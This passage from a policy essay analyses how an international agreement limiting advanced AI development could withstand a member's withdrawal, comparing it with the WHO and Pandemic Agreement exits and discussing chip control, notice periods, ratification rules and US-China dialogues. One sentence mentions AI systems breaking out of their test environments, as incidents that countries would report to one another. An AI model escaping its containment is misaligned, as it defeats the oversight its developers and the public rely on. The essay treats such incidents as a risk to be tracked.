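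One country can undermine a pandemic agreement as well as an AI agreement, since hiding an outbreak can let a pandemic start. An AI limit that some countries evade could still delay development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Whether that delay would be worthwhile depends on how much safety research people could finish in that time.

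Incomplete membership matters even less for narrower aims. Ten countries that exchange reports of AI systems breaking out of their test environments can learn from them even if an eleventh country shares none.

A state that left the agreement to build superintelligence would also endanger itself. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which a state can acquire without harming its own population. This danger should deter a government that believes in it, but the government most likely to leave is one that thinks it can control the superintelligence.

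For such a government, the gain could be enormous. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers any AI treaty vulnerable for this reason. In the earlier example, Ruritania received 3 a year for staying in a treaty, or 5 in its first year outside and 1 a year after that. Call the first-year payoff for leaving T, and let d again be the value Ruritania puts on next year compared with this one. It stays if:

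d ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1)

The threshold rises from 0.5 when T is 5 to 0.96 when T is 50, at which point only an extremely patient government would stay. If leaving produced a lasting lead worth 5 every year, even a perfectly patient government would leave, because it would never be worse off later.

Manheim proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gain. If T is 50, Ruritania has to lose at least 47 from the punishment in the first year. Nobody has managed to collect the unpaid American dues to WHO, and a state with much more advanced AI than its neighbours might be even harder to punish. Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence created by a defection could use the agreement as a guide to remedying that defection, but negotiators can't count on this.

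### Who controls the chips?

WHO had little to withhold from the United States, since its outbreak reports are public. Members of an AI agreement might have more to withhold from a state that leaves, because advanced training takes thousands of specialized chips and Taiwan makes most of the world's supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls to stop the spread of advanced chips. The MIRI draft would also give members a benefit, by letting them keep running existing AI systems on their chips under supervision.

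But only some countries have that leverage. The United States and its partners could cut off Brazil's supply if it left, but if the United States left, the others would be trying to isolate the country where Nvidia designs its chips and where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build leading models. They would need help from Taiwan, which could hardly join a treaty that China helped to run. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. But because Taiwan relies on American support against China, it seems unlikely to use that arrangement to help isolate the United States.

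Vaccine production is concentrated too, and this has given WHO little power over the governments where the factories stand.

A country cut off from new chips would also keep the ones it already has. Better training methods reduce how many chips it needs, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research as well as hardware. And developers have already released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many powerful models, so anyone can keep using those models.

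Hardware locks could help control the chips that states already hold. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and licences that several countries would have to renew for a chip to keep running. A departing state would then lose its computing power whether or not it cooperated. But the same lock would let a rival shut down hospitals' AI systems during a trade dispute, and current monitoring technology probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. Finke assumes in his proposal that members can't disable one another's chips, which seems prudent for now.

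### How much could change during a notice period?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

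| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice proposed by Finke | 4 | 1.1 | About twofold |
| Notice in the 2023 compute-cap draft | 6 | 1.7 | About threefold |
| Notice in the MIRI draft | 12 | 3.3 | About tenfold |
| Minimum time in the Pandemic Agreement, from joining to leaving | 36 | 10 | About a thousandfold |

In November 2026 the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten times that is nearly seven working weeks, and a thousand times that is about 13 working years. These multiples are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will hold for three months, let alone three years.

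The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would put growth between eightfold and thirteenfold over one year, and between roughly 550-fold and 2,200-fold over three.

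It is less clear what the trend means outside a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 and 41 times those of the tasks AI was completing inside the two companies. Naam also finds that the real-world figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolation predicted.

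The calculation assumes that development is unrestricted. If a departing state obeyed a cap on training until its notice period ended, it would presumably progress more slowly. The tenfold figure applies to a government that stops complying on the day it gives notice, or to a rival that never joined.

A long notice period gives the members that stay more time to prepare, but it holds back a member that is leaving because an outsider is catching up. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If the United States stood still for a year's notice while a rival outside the agreement, also seven months behind, kept advancing, the United States would end the year five months behind. A president who expected that would probably ignore the notice period.

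Scher and colleagues need the longer period because the departing state has to dispose of its chips, although their draft gives new members only 120 days to locate and gather theirs. Members could instead end a state's obligations when inspectors finish their work, rather than on a fixed date. That would prevent a government from simply waiting for its obligations to expire, but it would also let inspectors delay an exit they disliked.

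### What to settle before the treaty begins

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement without its most difficult annex, and eighteen months later no state could sign it. An AI agreement would also have rules that are hard to settle, most likely those on inspecting data centres or on when to relax the limits. If negotiators finished these rules before adoption, ratification could start at once, and no government could later block the rest of the text by holding out on them. But negotiators might then fail to agree on any text. WHO's negotiators secured most of theirs in 2025 only because they postponed the argument about pathogens.

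*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* instead proposes a quickly agreed convention on shared principles, with separate protocols on the most urgent problems. States could join the convention without waiting for every protocol. But the first protocol to the tobacco treaty took effect thirteen years after the main treaty, and an AI convention might restrict very little until its protocols took effect.

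Finke would start the limit immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it, which a new organization would propose during the five years. This seems the best of the three for keeping a limit in place while talks continue, but it shares a weakness with the PABS annex. If the parties can't agree after five years, they can extend the limit for two years or end it, so a government that wants it removed may only have to refuse every proposal. Developers who expected that refusal could spend the last year preparing much larger training runs.

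An AI agreement would also have to specify which states must ratify it before it takes effect. Any sixty states can bring the Pandemic Agreement into force, even if none of them makes vaccines. The 2023 compute-cap draft would need only two, and neither would have to have a data centre. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would avoid a treaty that binds only countries with little to restrict, and neither power would have to accept limits before the other did.

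If an agreement takes effect only after every country on a list ratifies it, each of those countries has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify, and it is still not in force. Negotiators could instead require ratification by countries that together hold a set share of the world's AI chips, much as the Paris Agreement required countries responsible for 55% of emissions. But if the threshold were 80%, any country with more than a fifth of the chips would still have a veto.

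Such a rule affects only the start of a treaty. If the United States ratified and later left, the others would remain bound unless the text released them. A clause suspending the limits when a named state leaves would reassure China that it would not be holding back alone, but it would also let one government end the agreement for everyone, as Japan did with the naval treaty.

### Updating the technical rules

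A limit on the number of operations used in training soon becomes outdated, because developers learn to train more capable models with the same number. An AI body could update the limit through an opt-out rule like the one in the International Health Regulations. It would announce a lower limit, which would bind every member that didn't object by a deadline.

Even that might be slow. Most governments had ten months to reject the health amendments, and AI capability on METR's measure would increase nearly sevenfold in that time. Ten months was also too short for several parliaments.

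Refusals would do more damage to an AI agreement than to a health agreement. If Germany rejects a new duty on misinformation, its neighbours still get its outbreak reports, but if one country rejects a tighter limit on AI training, developers can move their largest runs there.

The MIRI draft avoids this problem by giving most members no opt-out. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. That is fast enough, but Ruritania would be agreeing in advance to rules set by an official whom the United States and China appoint and can dismiss. Governments that objected to WHO's much weaker powers would presumably object to these. A compromise might allow quick temporary changes to numerical limits and require ratification for anything broader.

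### Money, expertise and companies

WHO had to plan deep cuts when the United States announced its exit, although other donors provided most of its money. An AI body that relied on one or two members would be more vulnerable. Under the MIRI draft, only members of the council pay for the regular budget. If the United States and China split a $500 million budget equally, the exit of either would cost the body $250 million. Capping each member's share at 10% would limit the loss to $50 million, which a reserve could cover while the other members raised their dues.

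A cap would force poorer members to pay more or accept a smaller inspectorate, and governments that pay less may lose interest. The largest powers might also refuse to let countries contributing a few million dollars oversee their data centres.

A departing power's money may be easier to replace than its intelligence and inspectors. The MIRI draft relies on members' intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and it requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in person. If the United States withdrew its inspectors, nobody could give the American approval. The agreement's governing body would need its own trained inspectors, with substitutes from other countries, well before any exit, but rival states may be reluctant to train and admit them.

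Placing duties directly on companies would make the agreement less dependent on governments. As with WHO's contracts with vaccine makers, a company's promise to accept audits or report incidents could outlast its government's membership. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a handful of contracts would cover most of those models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing that an international network of AI safety institutes audit models, information security and company practices, and have the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

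But AI companies need a reason to sign. WHO can offer virus samples, while an AI body would have to offer something like access to chips or markets, both of which governments control. A contract would also protect least against the most worrying kind of exit, in which a government wants its companies to build something the agreement forbids. The US government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models, and it could also bar a company from admitting foreign auditors.

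*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that follow the text of a treaty. A company that left the treaty along with its government could presumably retrain its agents.

### Returning states and side deals

An AI agreement could make returning as easy as WHO did for the Soviet bloc, by letting a new government rejoin by letter, without a new vote in its legislature. This would matter if the exit had been one leader's decision, as the first American exit from the Paris Agreement was.

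A country that leaves an AI agreement might return with a model that the agreement prohibits. Suppose Ruritania leaves for a year, trains a model with ten times the permitted computing power, and then asks to return. If it can keep the model, every other member has a reason to leave and do the same. If it has to delete the model, it may prefer to stay outside, and inspectors could never be sure that it had destroyed every copy. The least bad rule might be to readmit Ruritania at once but keep the model in a monitored facility until inspectors had tested it. The MIRI draft reduces the problem by taking away a departing state's chips, but a state that had given up its whole AI industry might never recover enough to want to return.

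A major power that left could also try to win over the remaining members one at a time, as the United States has done in health with its specimen agreements. In AI, it might offer cheap chips or early access to its best models in exchange for data centre sites. The MIRI draft addresses part of this. It would bar members from providing chips for prohibited research or assisting it in any other way, and would require the technical body's approval for every transfer of AI chips, with 14 days' notice.

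Such limits stop one member from gaining at the others' expense, but they are hardest on countries with the fewest alternatives. A government that needs computing power for its hospitals may reasonably accept an American offer if it can get nothing through the agreement, just as health ministers took money for HIV treatment. A ban on side deals would therefore have to include a supply of chips or services for poorer members. If the departing state had been the main supplier, the remaining members would have to find replacements quickly.

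### Easy exit as the price of joining

One view is that strict exit terms would defeat their own purpose, because no major power would accept them. The history of WHO supports this. The United States might never have joined without a right to leave, since Congress agreed to membership in 1948 only after reserving the right to withdraw on a year's notice. The country then took part for more than 75 years.

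The argument for allowing withdrawal may be stronger for AI. Finke expects governments to change their assessments of its risks and benefits unusually fast, so they will want a credible way out. He also thinks a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, particularly if the other states can't shut down its data centres. If it leaves openly, they at least know what is happening.

However, members that expect a partner to leave will hold back less, and the first exit could start a race. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal for that reason. Their terms assume that leaders have become very worried about superintelligence, in which case governments might accept conditions that now look impossible. If governments are only as concerned as they were in 2026, an agreement with a short notice period for withdrawal and good monitoring seems more realistic than one that requires a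 superpower to surrender its chips.

### Would domestic law or informal coordination last longer?

An opinion article in UN Today argues that a comprehensive AI treaty is unrealistic because verification is nearly impossible. It instead favours an incremental approach in which major powers align on risk thresholds, coordinate standards for evaluating models and share incident reports.

Domestic law doesn't lapse when another country leaves an agreement, and regulators and courts can enforce it against companies, which no AI treaty body can do today. Belfield's proposals begin with national rules, including a requirement for approval before large training runs. An international agency could then harmonize and monitor those rules.

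However, those rules last only as long as they have political support. A legislature that restricts its own companies may reverse course if it believes foreign competitors are pulling ahead, and without inspections abroad it can't check whether they are. Domestic law therefore seems a good way to secure testing, audits and incident reporting, which a country might want whatever others do, but it is a weaker basis for a costly limit on development.

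Informal coordination is quicker to arrange than a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries scheduled a dialogue on AI for November 2026, separate from their channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither government needed its legislature's approval, and there is no treaty for a later president to renounce.

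The AI commitments are vague. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Informal contact can outlast a formal exit, as some contact between American scientists and WHO did, but a government can restrict it without any notice period. Two governments with a telephone line between them could stop answering it just as easily. The line would still be useful while both sides answered, because a warning about one dangerous incident has value even if no other warning follows. A limit on AI training needs a right to inspect the other country's data centres, because neither country is likely to hold back for long without one.
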